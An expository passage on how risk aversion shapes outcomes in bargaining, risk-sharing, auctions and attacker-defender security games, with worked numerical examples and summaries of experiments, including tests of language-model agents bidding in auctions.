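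If the agreement is risky, greater risk aversion can shrink the gain. Suppose two CARA agents share a venture whose profit is normally distributed with a standard deviation of $100, and both get nothing if they disagree. They can split the risk in any way they like. With α = 0.01 on both sides, the best split of the risk costs them $25 in combined certainty equivalent. If one agent's α doubles, this cost rises to $33.33. The effect on its opponent depends on the average profit:

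| Average profit | Opponent's gain when both have α = 0.01 | Opponent's gain when the agent has α = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $87.50 | $95.16 |
| $60 | $17.50 | $13.75 |

When the venture is very profitable relative to its risk, the opponent gains more from the agent's weaker bargaining than it loses from the smaller total, but it loses overall when the profit barely compensates for the risk. The agent loses in both cases. In the $60 venture, its gain falls from $17.50 to $12.92.

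Li and colleagues also give a condition, for CARA agents and normally distributed payoffs, under which greater risk aversion in the agent increases the total gain to be divided. If the opponent has risk aversion r₁ and the agent has r₂, this happens when the variance of the agent's fallback exceeds r₁²/(r₁ + r₂)² times the variance of the agreement. That factor is one quarter when the two sides are equally risk-averse, and zero when the opponent is risk-neutral, because a risk-neutral opponent can take all the risk in the agreement.

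This protection fails if the agent has to bear some risk for the deal to work. In Li and colleagues' example, an employer cannot observe a worker's effort and must tie pay to output. Effort e produces an average output of e and costs the worker e²/2, both in units of $100. Without randomness in output, the two sides can gain $50 in total. Under Nash's solution, a risk-neutral employer gets $25 from a risk-neutral worker and $26.50 from a risk-averse one with α = 0.01. If luck adds a standard deviation of $100 to output, performance pay exposes the risk-averse worker to risk. The best contract then gives the worker half of any extra output instead of all of it, and the total gain falls to $25. The employer gets only $12.88, so it would rather hire someone less risk-averse.

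### Paying the side that bears the risk

In many contracts, one party receives a fixed payment and the other, the residual claimant, receives whatever is left. For example, a firm pays its employees a salary and keeps what remains. Lucy White's 2008 theory predicts that bearing the risk may help a risk-averse residual claimant, though one might expect it to hurt.

Suppose two players with square-root utility are dividing a sum that is equally likely to be €12 or €28, and both get nothing if they disagree. If the sum were a certain €20, each would receive €10. With the risky sum, Nash's solution pays the fixed side only €8.40. Risk lowers the claimant's utility from the whole deal but raises the average value of one more euro to it, so it bargains harder. In Rausser and Simon's terms, its elasticity rises. The claimant now receives €11.60 on average, which it values at exactly €10, so the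 €1.60 premium fully compensates it for the risk.

A square-root claimant gains even more from the switch when its opponent is risk-neutral. It gets €6.67 of a sure €20, but its share of the risky sum has a certainty equivalent of €7.39. The risk reduces its disadvantage but doesn't remove it, because a risk-neutral claimant would get €10 on average in either case.

In *Bargaining with a Residual Claimant*, Embrey, Hyndman and Riedl (2014) tested the theory with 48 students at Maastricht University. Each student played ten rounds in the same role, either as the residual claimant or as the player with the fixed payment. In each round, randomly matched pairs had four minutes to exchange offers and could not communicate in any other way. They bargained over five uncertain sums, each averaging €20, and learned the actual amount only after agreeing. If they failed to agree, both got nothing. Afterwards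 the experimenters measured each student's attitude to risk with six lotteries.

| Possible sums, equally likely | Average agreed fixed payment | Disagreements | Claimant's average, counting disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| €20 | €10.16 | 4.2% | €9.4 |
| €16, €20, €24 | €9.68 | 6.2% | €9.7 |
| €16, €24 | €9.61 | 14.6% | €8.9 |
| €12, €20, €28 | €9.09 | 10.4% | €9.8 |
| €12, €28 | €8.80 | 18.8% | €9.1 |

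The last column is calculated from the reported payments and disagreement rates, with each sum taken at its €20 average. Claimants extracted a premium for bearing risk, and it grew with the risk. They agreed to pay €1.36 less for the riskiest sum than for the sure one. But talks over the riskiest sum also failed more than four times as often as talks over the sure one, though the theory predicts no disagreements. Claimants lost more from the extra failures than they gained from the premium.

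Embrey and colleagues link the failures to competing ideas of fairness. They asked players what a neutral arbitrator would award the fixed side from the riskiest sum. Players in that role answered €9.58 on average, and claimants answered €8.06. The average amount that players agreed on fell between the two.

As in bargaining over a fixed sum, a player's own risk aversion led to worse terms. The study estimated that a fixed-payment player with square-root utility accepted about €1 less than a risk-neutral one. It estimated that a claimant with the same utility gave away about €0.80 more than a risk-neutral one when the sum was certain, but less than €0.10 more when it was riskiest. An opponent therefore had little to gain from a claimant's risk aversion when the claimant was bearing a lot of risk.

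Less risk-averse claimants benefited most from bargaining over a risky sum, although the theory predicted that more risk-averse claimants would. In agreements, the certainty equivalent of the less risk-averse group's share was €0.63 higher than with the sure €20, while the more risk-averse group showed no significant change. The side with the fixed payoff could not see its partner's attitude to risk, so it may have paid what an average claimant would need, which was more than a claimant who hardly minded the risk required.

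The published version, *Bargaining with a residual claimant* (Embrey, Hyndman and Riedl, 2021), attributes the result to weak bargaining by the players who receive a fixed payment. The 2014 paper found that these players, especially the more risk-averse ones, demanded less, conceded more and accepted offers more readily when the sum was risky. Their payment was certain once they had a deal, so their only risk was failing to reach one. The cautious player lost money to the player who bore the risk in the sum.

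Even so, when claimants in a further set of sessions with new participants could choose between two sums before bargaining, they chose the safer one about two thirds of the time. The exception was the choice between a sure €20 and a sum with three possible outcomes, where just over half took the risk. Unlike the two-outcome sums, a three-outcome sum could turn out to be €20, so an even split of the average might leave both players with the same amount.

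### Choosing how much risk to share

In the insurance example, both sides know what risk the client faces, but in some markets traders can misrepresent the risks they hold, which gives the less risk-averse side another way to profit. *The Effect of Market Power on Risk-Sharing* (Anthropelos, 2012) models traders who value a payoff X at its average minus γ times its variance, where a larger γ means more risk aversion. For normally distributed payoffs, this value is a CARA agent's certainty equivalent, with γ = α/2.

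Each trader starts with a risky portfolio and declares a portfolio to be shared. A rule then divides and prices the declared risks as a competitive market would. If everyone declares truthfully, this divides the risk in the best possible way. But each trader has a reason to declare only part of its own risk and to claim exposure to the other's. A trader who appears to already hold the other's risk seems to need more compensation for taking on more, so the price moves in its favour.

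When two traders both do this, they exchange exactly half as much risk as in the competitive outcome. Let V be the variance of the payoff they would have exchanged competitively. The first trader's gain from trade changes from

γ₁V to (γ₁ + 2γ₂)V/4.

The second number is larger when γ₁ is less than two thirds of γ₂, so a trader whose risk aversion is below this threshold does better than in the competitive outcome. Its better price outweighs the loss from sharing less risk, a loss that matters less to it than to the other side.

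Together, the two traders lose a quarter of the competitive gain. If the second trader is four times as risk-averse as the first, the first trader's gain rises from γ₁V to 2.25γ₁V, and the second's falls from 4γ₁V to 1.5γ₁V.

For a client with γ = 0.005 who faces the $100 risk, full cover is worth $12.50 more than its average cost. (The exact CARA figure is $12.01, because a coin toss is not normally distributed.) In the competitive outcome, an almost risk-neutral insurer with no risks of its own earns almost nothing, and the client keeps the $12.50. In the strategic outcome, the insurer covers only half the loss and charges $31.25, against an average payout of $25. The insurer gains $6.25 and the client about $3.13. The remaining $3.13 is lost because the client still carries half the risk.

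Anthropelos shows that these distortions disappear as the number of traders grows, provided that their risk aversion and the size of their risks stay within bounds. With only two traders, the less risk-averse trader's advantage depends on being able to claim risks it does not hold. In a restricted version of the model, where traders can misstate only the size of their own portfolios, low risk aversion no longer guarantees a gain over the competitive outcome. An insurer with no risks of its own would have nothing to misstate under this restriction. If the two portfolios are uncorrelated, a trader whose portfolio is small enough relative to the other's does worse than in the competitive outcome at every level of risk aversion.

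Traders may accept this restriction voluntarily, because claiming risks that only a counterparty holds could damage future business with that counterparty. A client could also insist on the restriction by asking for evidence of the insurer's existing exposures before agreeing to a price.

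## First-price auctions with risk-averse human and AI bidders

When a cautious agent sells a gamble or buys insurance, having a second buyer or insurer protects it, because the two compete on price until neither profits from its caution. In an auction, the cautious agents compete with each other. If several want the same object and each will pay extra to avoid losing it, the seller receives the extra money.

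How much the seller collects depends on the auction's rules. In a first-price sealed-bid auction, each bidder submits one secret bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. A second-price sealed-bid auction works the same way, except that the winner pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's value is the most it could pay without losing money.

### How caution raises a first-price bid

A bidder in a first-price auction that bids its full value gains nothing by winning, so it has to bid less to make a profit. A lower bid increases the profit from winning but reduces the chance of winning.

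Suppose a bidder values an object at $80. Its only rival's value is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $100, and the rival bids half of that value. A bid of $40 wins with probability 0.8 and earns $40 if it wins, or $32 on average. A bid of $50 always wins and earns $30. A risk-neutral bidder prefers to bid $40, but a bidder with square-root utility gives up $2 on average to be sure of winning, because √30 ≈ 5.48 is more than 0.8 × √40 ≈ 5.06.

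The rival may be cautious too, so the full calculation has to find bids that are best replies to each other. Take n bidders with power utility x^g and values spread evenly from 0 to 1, and suppose that every rival bids a fraction k of its value. A bid of b beats one rival with probability b/k and all of them with probability (b/k)^(n−1). A bidder with value v therefore maximises

(v − b)^g × (b/k)^(n−1).

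The logarithm of this has zero slope when g/(v − b) = (n − 1)/b, which gives

b = (n − 1)/(n − 1 + g) × v.

The best fraction to bid does not depend on k, the fraction that rivals bid. If every bidder bids the best fraction of its value, none gains by changing its bid, so these bids are an equilibrium.

With two bidders, each bidder maximises a quantity proportional to (v − b)^g × b. This is Nash's product for dividing v between a cautious player and a risk-neutral one, so a winning bidder keeps g/(1 + g) of its value, the same share the cautious player gets in bargaining. A risk-neutral bidder (g = 1) bids half its value, while a bidder with square-root utility (g = 1/2) bids two thirds.

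The higher of two values averages 2/3, so the seller's average revenue is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 from risk-neutral bidders and 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 from square-root bidders. If values run up to $100, the seller's revenue rises from $33.33 to $44.44, and each bidder's average profit falls from $16.67 to $11.11. The bidder with the higher value wins in both cases, so the seller gains what the bidders together lose.

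More bidders leave less for caution to give away:

| Bidders | Bid as a share of value, g = 1 | Bid as a share of value, g = 1/2 | Seller's revenue, g = 1 | Seller's revenue, g = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 66.7% | $33.33 | $44.44 |
| 3 | 66.7% | 80% | $50.00 | $60.00 |
| 5 | 80% | 88.9% | $66.67 | $74.07 |
| 10 | 90% | 94.7% | $81.82 | $86.12 |

The direction of the effect doesn't depend on power utility or on evenly spread values. Pease and Whitmeyer (2026), in *On Risk Aversion in Auctions*, call one bid "safer" than another if a bidder who prefers it will still prefer it after becoming more risk-averse. When bidders know what the object is worth to them, the higher of two reasonable first-price bids is always safer. It earns less profit when the lower bid would also have won, but it wins some auctions that the lower bid would have lost. They prove that if bidders are in symmetric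 positions and those with higher values bid more, then when all bidders become more risk-averse, bids rise or stay the same at every value.

### Why a second-price auction gives the seller no such gain

In a second-price auction, a bidder does best to bid exactly what the object is worth to it. Suppose again that the object is worth $80. If the highest rival bid is $70, a bid of $80 wins and earns the bidder $10. If the highest rival bid is $90, winning would mean a $10 loss, and a bid of $80 avoids it. The rival's bid sets the price, so the bidder's own bid determines only whether it wins, and a bid of $80 wins exactly when winning is profitable. No other bid does better, whatever the rivals bid, so the bidder's attitude to risk does not change its best bid.

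In a second-price auction with two bidders, the seller receives the lower value, which averages $33.33 however cautious the bidders are. A first-price auction with risk-neutral bidders brings in the same average revenue. A seller who expects caution can earn up to a third more, in the square-root case, by choosing the first-price format. The seller doesn't need to know how cautious any particular bidder is, unlike the buyer who had to decide between offering $38 and $44 for a coin toss.

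CARA bidders show what the seller is being paid for. With one rival and values spread evenly from zero, a CARA bidder's equilibrium first-price bid is

b = (1/α) × ln[(e^(αv) − 1)/(αv)].

For α = 0.01, the bid is $5.04 when the object is worth $10 to the bidder, $54.13 when it is worth $100 and $769.74 when it is worth $1,000. A risk-neutral bidder would bid half the value each time, so caution again costs far more at large stakes, adding $269.74 to the bid for the $1,000 object but only 4 cents for the $10 one.

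If the CARA bidder with a value of $100 wins a second-price auction instead, it pays its rival's value, which could be anything from $0 to $100 and averages $50. It would pay up to $54.13 to have a fixed price instead, which is exactly what it bids in the first-price auction. The first-price seller is in effect a monopoly insurer that removes the price risk and charges the full premium, so the CARA bidder is indifferent between the two auctions. A square-root bidder is worse off in the first-price auction, because competition makes it bid $66.67 when it would pay at most $55.56 for a fixed price.

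### Language models as bidders

Researchers have started to build markets in which AI agents bid against each other. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026), language-model agents bid for partly finished tasks, and an agent's valuation depends on what later bidders will pay for its output. In a first-price auction, an agent has to bid below its valuation to make a profit, so caution could cost it money just as it can cost a person.

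*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024; results revised September 2026) compared five models with people. In the auctions most relevant here, three copies of a model bid against each other, with values drawn uniformly from $0 to $49. Each copy received the rules, its own value and instructions to maximise expected profit. The risk-neutral equilibrium is to bid two thirds of the value in the first-price auction and the full value in the second-price auction. The table gives the average distance from these bids, as a percentage of the average equilibrium bid, and the direction of the errors. For the models, the direction is based only on bids more than 2% away from equilibrium.

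| Bidder | First-price deviation | Direction | Second-price deviation | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 24.8% | 68% too high | 5.6% | 92% too high |
| GPT-4o | 27.6% | 86% too high | 8.7% | 81% too low |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24.1% | 98% too high | 9.7% | About two thirds too high |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.1% | 90% too high | 3.0% | All too low |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.1% | No errors above 2% | 0.2% | One error above 2% |
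| Llama-3-8B | 38.2% | 82% too low | 54.9% | 94% too low |

The human figures are rough, because Shah and colleagues reconstructed them from published summaries of earlier experiments.

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash overbid in the first-price auction, as risk-averse bidders would. The amount they overbid is also consistent with risk aversion. In a three-bidder auction, a bidder with square-root utility bids 80% of its value, which is 20% above the risk-neutral bid.

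The second-price results are evidence against this reading. Risk aversion does not change the best bid in these auctions when bidders know their values, yet all three models made errors, and GPT-4o and Gemini mostly bid too low. GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before each bid, had the same instructions and bid almost exactly at the risk-neutral equilibrium in both auctions. This suggests the other models were bad at working out the profit-maximising bid, rather than cautious. Shah and colleagues gave every bidder the same objective and did not test how bidders with different attitudes to risk would behave.

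Wording changed the bids even when the payoffs stayed the same. Shah and colleagues described the second-price auction as a clock on which the price rises until bidders drop out at their chosen limits. GPT-4o's average deviation fell from 11.8% to 6.2% and Claude's from 8.1% to 7.1%, but Gemini's rose from 5.0% to 9.3%. In an earlier version of the study, the models played repeated auctions with instructions to explore many strategies, "including possibly risky or aggressive options", and some bid more than the object was worth to them. This overbidding almost disappeared when the researchers ran a single auction and asked the models only to maximize expected profit. When the researchers instead removed the steps in which models planned and reflected on their bids, the models bid much the same in first-price and second-price auctions.

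All five models date from 2024 or 2025. If later reasoning models bid as GPT-5-mini did, a seller will gain little from choosing a first-price auction when bidders know their own values. GPT-5-mini was much less accurate in common-value auctions, in which the object is worth the same to everyone but each bidder has only a noisy estimate of that value. Its deviation was 30.2% under first-price rules and 14.8% under second-price rules. The bidder with the highest estimate usually wins such an auction, and a bidder that doesn't account for this will overpay even if it is risk-neutral.

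### Other explanations of overbidding

Economists have argued for decades about why people overbid in first-price auctions. Risk aversion is among the most popular explanations, and some direct evidence supports it. In *An Experimental Test of Precautionary Bidding*, Kocher, Pahlke and Trautmann (2010) measured students' risk attitudes before an auction and used them to predict their bids. For objects of known value, the predictions for 75 students did not differ significantly from their bids. But a second group of 75, whose risk attitudes were measured differently, bid significantly more than predicted.

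The stakes in these auctions were only a few euros, so Rabin's criticism applies. Risk aversion can explain the overbidding only if people treat the money in the experiment separately from the rest of their wealth.

A bidder might also distort probabilities. If p is the chance of winning, a bidder with power utility chooses the bid that maximises (v − b)^g × p. The same bid also maximises (v − b) × p^(1/g), which is the first expression raised to the power 1/g. This second expression describes a bidder that values money at face value but underweights its chance of winning. A bidder with square-root utility therefore bids the same as one that values money at face value but treats p as p², and we can't distinguish them with any amount of data from these auctions.

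The seller earns the same from either bidder, but the difference would matter to an opponent in a later negotiation. The bidder that treats a probability p as p² is the dual-theory player from the bargaining models, whose caution doesn't reduce its share under Nash's solution.

Other kinds of probability weighting produce different bids from power utility. Many people seem to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. Against rivals whose bids are spread evenly, such a bidder would bid too much when its value is high and too little when its value is low, whereas power utility predicts overbidding at every value.

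Mistaken beliefs can also look like risk aversion. A risk-neutral bidder that thinks it has four rivals bids 80% of its value. If it has only two, it bids the same as a bidder with square-root utility that knows it has two rivals.

Bidders may also bid higher to avoid the regret of losing and then learning that they could have won at a profit. Richard Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Elena Katok studied this by varying what bidders learned after each auction. According to *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025), bidders in one condition saw how much profit they had missed by losing. Risk aversion gives bidders no direct reason to bid differently in that condition, although they may also learn from the information.

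Some human overbidding cannot come from risk aversion, because people also overbid in second-price auctions. In the experiment that Shah and colleagues used as their benchmark, 67% of second-price bids were above the bidder's value and only 6% were below it. People may overbid because they dislike seeing someone else win.

### Choosing a bidding agent's attitude to risk

In a first-price auction, a bidder gains nothing from a rival's caution, even if it knows exactly how cautious the rival is. Bichler, Ewert and Ockenfels (2025), in *Equilibrium Analysis in Markets with Asymmetric Utility Functions*, show that if an opponent bids any fixed fraction of its value, a risk-neutral firm's best reply is to bid half its own value, capped at the opponent's highest possible bid. Against an opponent that bids two thirds of its value, the firm never reaches that cap, so it bids as it would have anyway.

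The opponent's caution hurts the firm. With values up to $100, the firm earns $12.50 on average against this opponent, compared with $16.67 against a risk-neutral one. The cautious opponent earns $13.54, which is more than the firm earns but less than it would have earned if it had also bid half its value. The seller's revenue rises from $33.33 to $39.58.

Bichler and colleagues then asked what happens when firms can choose their agents' attitudes to risk. They had in mind markets such as online advertising, where the same firms compete thousands of times through automated bidders. Each firm wants the highest average profit but can give its agent a utility function x^g, with g chosen from a menu that includes values above 1, which make the agent risk-seeking. The agents then play the equilibrium for the chosen pair of utility functions. Most of these equilibria have no formula, so they computed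 them numerically.

They compared first-price auctions with all-pay auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but every bidder pays its bid, as when firms spend money competing for a single contract. The table shows a selection of their results, as average profits for firm A and firm B:

| Agents chosen | First-price: A, B | All-pay: A, B |
|---|---|---|
| Both risk-neutral | $16.75, $16.75 | $16.51, $16.51 |
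| A risk-averse (g = 0.8), B risk-neutral | $16.03, $15.41 | $16.58, $14.57 |
| Both risk-averse (g = 0.8) | $14.83, $14.83 | $14.81, $14.81 |
| A risk-seeking (g = 1.2), B risk-neutral | $17.03, $17.75 | $16.11, $18.07 |
| Both risk-seeking (g = 1.2) | $18.13, $18.13 | $17.77, $17.77 |

When two firms can each choose a risk-neutral or risk-seeking agent to bid in a first-price auction, each does best with the most risk-seeking agent available, whatever the other chooses. This agent bids low and accepts a greater chance of losing. The other firm's agent never needs to bid above the highest bid it could face, so it also bids less when its value is high. If firm A chooses the most risk-seeking agent, it loses some auctions but wins others at a lower price. Firm B gains even more from A's choice, and can gain again by making the same choice. Bichler and colleagues suggest this could explain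 why automated bidders sometimes bid below the equilibrium of a single auction.

In the all-pay auction, a risk-averse agent bids very little when its value is low, because it will probably lose and still have to pay its bid. When its value is high, it bids more than a risk-neutral agent to reduce the risk of paying and still losing. If firm A chooses this agent, A's profit rises slightly and firm B's falls by almost $2. B's best available reply is to choose a risk-averse agent too, which leaves each firm with $14.81 instead of $16.51. Bichler and colleagues write that the equilibrium choices raise the bidders' payoffs in both auctions, but in their own figures, payoffs fall in the all-pay auction.

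The all-pay result is also less reliable. The exact profit with two risk-neutral agents is $16.67 in both auctions, so the numerical method is off by $0.16 in the all-pay auction, which is more than the $0.07 that A gains by switching to g = 0.8. The first-price gains are larger, and the researchers found the same pattern with three bidders and with bell-shaped distributions of values.

When two firms in a first-price auction can each choose only a risk-neutral or a risk-averse bidding agent, the risk-neutral agent earns more whichever one the other firm chooses. A firm worried about exploitation should therefore use a risk-neutral agent, even if the other firm uses a risk-averse one.

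Going further and choosing a risk-seeking agent works only if the rival knows about it and responds. An agent that bids v/2.2, the equilibrium bid when both agents have g = 1.2, earns $16.53 against an unaware rival that keeps bidding v/2, while a risk-neutral agent would earn $16.67. The seller can also respond by switching to a second-price auction, where it would collect $33.33 on average, compared with $30.30 from two agents with g = 1.2 in a first-price auction.

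The firm also has to use this setting only in auctions of this kind. An agent with g = 1.2 would pay $56 for a coin toss worth $50 on average, so anyone selling gambles could easily exploit it.

### When the object's value is uncertain

Bidders often don't know what the object is worth to them, although we have assumed so far that they do. Broadcasters bid for the rights to the Olympic Games before they know which city will host them, and an agent in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* can't be sure what the next bidder will pay for its work. Bidders take on this risk only if they win.

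When winning is a gamble, cautious bidders bid less in a second-price auction. A bidder raises its bid until it is indifferent between losing and winning at that price. If it becomes more risk-averse, the gamble is less attractive, so it reaches that point at a lower price. Pease and Whitmeyer prove that when all bidders become more risk-averse, equilibrium bids fall or stay the same at every value. Bidders' caution can therefore reduce the seller's revenue.

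Risk-averse bidders in a first-price auction bid more to reduce the chance of losing, but they bid less when the object's value is uncertain. Péter Esö and Lucy White analysed both effects in 2004. Suppose that the object will turn out to be worth $50 more or $50 less than each bidder expects, with equal probability, and that all the bidders have constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) with α = 0.01. Each would pay up to $12.01 to remove this risk. In equilibrium, every bid falls by exactly $12.01, provided that even the lowest bidder still wants the object. The seller therefore bears the whole cost of the risk, and the bidders are as well off as they would be without it, because the lower price compensates the winner.

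Esö and White's main result is that bidders with decreasing absolute risk aversion are better off when the object's value is risky than when it has no risk. Such bidders mind a given gamble less as they become richer, a property that power utility has but CARA lacks. Kocher and colleagues divide the effect of the risk on these bidders into three parts. First, it lowers the object's value by the risk premium, which lowers bids. Second, it makes bidders more averse to other risks, including the risk of losing the auction, which raises bids. Third, it makes an extra dollar more valuable to a winner, who may need it if the object disappoints, and this lowers bids again. The third effect, called precautionary bidding, outweighs the second, so bids fall by more than the risk premium and the bidders gain overall.

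This advantage depends on the other bidders being cautious too. A risk-neutral rival wouldn't lower its bid, and the cautious bidder would lose to it more often.

A risk-neutral seller can remove the advantage by guaranteeing the object's value. In the CARA example, the guarantee costs the seller nothing on average and raises every bid by $12.01. Information that reduces the risk has a similar effect, so sellers have a reason to provide it. Bidders, as a group, may therefore be better off without that information.

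Kocher and colleagues tested the theory at the University of Munich. They asked 75 students for the lowest price at which they would sell each of eleven gambles, such as an even chance of €6.36 or €2.36. The students then took part in twelve first-price auctions in groups of three. Each student bid for two of the gambles and, in separate auctions, for sure amounts equal to the prices they had named for those gambles, without being told that the amounts matched. A student who values a gamble and a sure amount equally might be expected to bid the same for both.

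The student bid less for the gamble in 109 of the 150 pairs and more in only 35. Students left themselves a potential profit of about 15 cents per euro of value when bidding for sure amounts, and a further 18 cents when bidding for gambles. By these estimates, a student who valued the gamble above at €3.94, the average price, would bid €3.42 for a sure €3.94 but only €2.74 for the gamble.

The comparison with risk-neutral bidding also reversed. Students bid above the risk-neutral equilibrium for sure amounts but below it for gambles, so a seller of gambles who expected their caution to raise revenue would instead have earned less than under risk-neutral bidding.

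Two biases might have produced this result. Students may have named selling prices that were too high, or the auction may have made the gambles look like possible losses, because it described each one as an average value plus or minus a fixed sum. The experimenters therefore repeated the study with 75 new students, who chose between each gamble and a list of sure amounts instead of naming a price. The gap grew to 28 cents per euro. It was larger among students who turned down more bets involving losses, but more than 20 cents remained after allowing for this.

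## Security games between defenders and attackers

In a security game, a defender with too few guards to cover every target chooses at random which ones to guard. An attacker watches long enough to learn how often each target is guarded, then attacks one without knowing where the guards are that day. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg security game, after Heinrich von Stackelberg's model of a leader who commits to a strategy and a follower who responds. According to *Risk-Averse Strategies for Security Games with Execution and Observational Uncertainty*, the police at Los Angeles airport and the US Federal Air Marshals have used the approach.

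An attack may fail, and the defender controls how likely that is. A defender who knows that the attacker is risk-averse can therefore try to steer the attacker towards a less important target.

### Two targets and one patrol

Suppose one patrol guards either target A, worth 10, or target B, worth 4. An attacker who strikes the unguarded target takes its value from the defender, and one who strikes the guarded target is caught and takes nothing. If the patrol is at A with probability c, an attack on A yields 10(1 − c) on average and an attack on B yields 4c.

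Against a risk-neutral attacker, the defender does best to make the average loss the same at both targets. This gives c = 10/14, or about 0.71, and an average loss of about 2.86. Covering A less would let the attacker take more on average from A, and covering A more would let it take more from B.

An attacker with square-root utility compares (1 − c)√10 with c√4, which are equal at c ≈ 0.61. If coverage of A is just above that, the attacker prefers a 61% chance of 4 to a 39% chance of 10, so it attacks B and the defender's average loss falls to 2.45. But if the attacker is risk-neutral, it attacks A, and the average loss is 3.87.

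The table repeats the calculation for attackers with power utility x^g:

| Attacker the defender plans for | Coverage of A | Average loss if the defender is right | Average loss if the attacker is risk-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| g = 1 (risk-neutral) | 0.71 | 2.86 | 2.86 |
| g = 0.8 | 0.68 | 2.70 | 3.25 |
| g = 0.5 | 0.61 | 2.45 | 3.87 |
| g = 0.1 | 0.52 | 2.09 | 4.77 |

Moving one percentage point of coverage from A to B lowers the defender's loss by 0.04 if the attack comes at B and raises it by 0.10 if the attack comes at A. The defender should therefore depart from the 0.71 patrol only if it is more than 71% sure that the attacker is at least as risk-averse as the defender assumes. An attacker that is more risk-averse than expected still attacks B and does no extra harm, but one that is slightly less risk-averse switches to A, which raises the loss from 2.45 to 3.87. The defender can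 gain a margin of safety by covering A 65% of the time, which raises the loss at B to 2.60 but keeps every attacker with g up to about 0.67 away from A.

The defender gains only because the attacker sees the odds before choosing. If the two chose at the same time, the patrol would still guard A 61% of the time in equilibrium, but the attacker would choose A with probability 2/7. That probability depends on the defender's losses, not on the attacker's utility function, and it makes the defender's average loss 2.86 wherever the patrol goes.

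Holt, Sahu and Smith (2022), in *An experimental analysis of risk effects in attacker‐defender games*, tested a game with a similar property, in which a defender chose a high or low alert and an attacker chose whether to attack. In equilibrium, the cost of an attack should not affect how often attacks occur, even if players are risk-averse. In the laboratory, people attacked less when attacks cost more, so the equilibrium predicted their behaviour poorly.

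### Patrols for attackers of unknown risk aversion

Qian, Haskell and Tambe (2015), in *Robust Strategy against Unknown Risk-averse Attackers in Security Games*, define the robust patrol as the one with the highest guaranteed payoff against all risk-averse attackers, including risk-neutral ones as the limiting case. For each patrol, they identify the targets that at least one such attacker would choose. The guaranteed payoff is the defender's lowest payoff across those targets.

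In the two-target example, the robust patrol is the 0.71 patrol. The defender loses exactly what the attacker gains, so no attacker can do more damage than a risk-neutral one, who picks the target that hurts the defender most. Qian and colleagues prove this for all zero-sum games and conclude that the attacker's risk attitude does not matter in them. Their conclusion holds for the defender's guaranteed payoff, but a defender who knows that it faces the square-root attacker can do better than that by 0.41 per attack.

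When the defender and attacker value the targets differently, ignoring risk aversion can lead to very large losses for the defender. In an example by Qian and colleagues, one guard protects two targets. If the guard catches the attacker at either target, the defender gains 1 and the attacker loses 1. A successful attack earns the attacker 1 at the first target and 2 at the second. The defender loses 1 if the second target falls, but its loss at the first can be arbitrarily large, say 100.

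Against a risk-neutral attacker, the defender's best plan is to guard the first target 40% of the time and the second 60%. Either attack is then worth 0.2 to the attacker on average, so a tiny change in coverage is enough to make it choose the second target, which gives the defender an average payoff of about 0.2. But a risk-averse attacker prefers a 60% chance of gaining 1 to a 40% chance of gaining 2, so it attacks the first target, and the defender's average payoff is −59.6.

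The defender can solve this problem by guarding each target half the time. The chance of capture and the penalty are then the same at both targets. The second target pays more, so every attacker who prefers more money to less will choose it. The defender averages a payoff of 0, giving up 0.2 against a risk-neutral attacker to avoid losing about 60 against a risk-averse one.

Qian and colleagues also compared robust patrols with three alternatives in randomly generated games with 50 targets. The robust patrols did best in the worst case, as they were designed to. They also did best when the attacker chose at random among the targets that some risk-averse attacker might pick. The second test is more informative, although random choice is not a realistic model of how risk-averse attackers vary. The robust patrols' advantage shrank as the games became closer to zero-sum and disappeared in exactly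 zero-sum games.

A defender with records of past attacks can instead estimate how attackers respond to risk. *Exploiting Bounded Rationality in Risk-based Cyber Camouflage Games* applies this approach to computer networks. It estimates the parameters of attackers' responses from data because values from earlier studies may not fit a new setting, and it adds a robust version of the method for when the estimates are uncertain.

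### Which risks an attacker dislikes

The 0.61 patrol works only if the attacker dislikes the risk of being caught. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (Sinha, 2026) models players who average over the patrol odds and apply risk aversion, through a CARA certainty equivalent, only to uncertainty about the environment. If only the patrol is uncertain, such an attacker would behave as if it were risk-neutral and attack A under the 0.61 patrol, however large its α.

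Sinha applied the model to poaching in Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, using 1,592 locations recorded by elephants' GPS collars and grouped into ten targets. Poachers do not know where the elephants will be, so more risk-averse poachers spread their attacks over more targets. In response, the defender's two patrol teams concentrated on the places that elephants visited most.

Sinha tested whether this knowledge helped by computing patrols from the earlier 70% of the data and evaluating them on the rest, with poachers free to adjust. Patrols designed for the players' actual risk aversion did essentially no worse than patrols designed for risk-neutral players. They did noticeably better mainly when poachers were very risk-averse and each team could guard only one target. When the teams could cover up to seven targets between them, the gain was close to zero, presumably because there was little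 poaching left to redirect.

Experiments suggest that people's risk attitudes affect whether they attack, but that a single utility function may not predict their choices. *Behavioral validation for a game-theoretic model of attacker strategic decisions* (2025) found that participants who described themselves as more willing to take risks were significantly more likely to attack. *Attacker Deterrence and Perceived Risk in a Stackelberg Security Game* (Ridinger, John and colleagues, 2016) compared a defender who fully guards one randomly chosen target with one who imperfectly guards every target. Attackers preferred one scheme to the other although the expected payoffs were equal. If an attack can only succeed or fail, and each result pays the same under both schemes, equal expected payoffs mean equal odds of success. Risk aversion cannot then explain the preference, so the attackers must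 have perceived the two schemes differently.

### Attackers that imitate another type

An attacker has a reason to mislead a defender who learns from past attacks. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with one guard and two targets, A and B. The defender loses 1 if an attack on either target succeeds, while the attacker gains 3 from a successful attack on A and 1 from one on B. A defender who knows these payoffs guards A three quarters of the time. On average, the attacker then gains 0.75 and the defender loses 0.25.

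Suppose the attacker behaves from the start as though A were worth only 1 to it. The defender concludes that the targets are equally attractive and guards each half the time. The attacker then attacks A and gains 1.5 on average, and the defender's loss doubles to 0.5. Attacking A doesn't expose the pretense, because an attacker who really valued both targets at 1 could also choose A.

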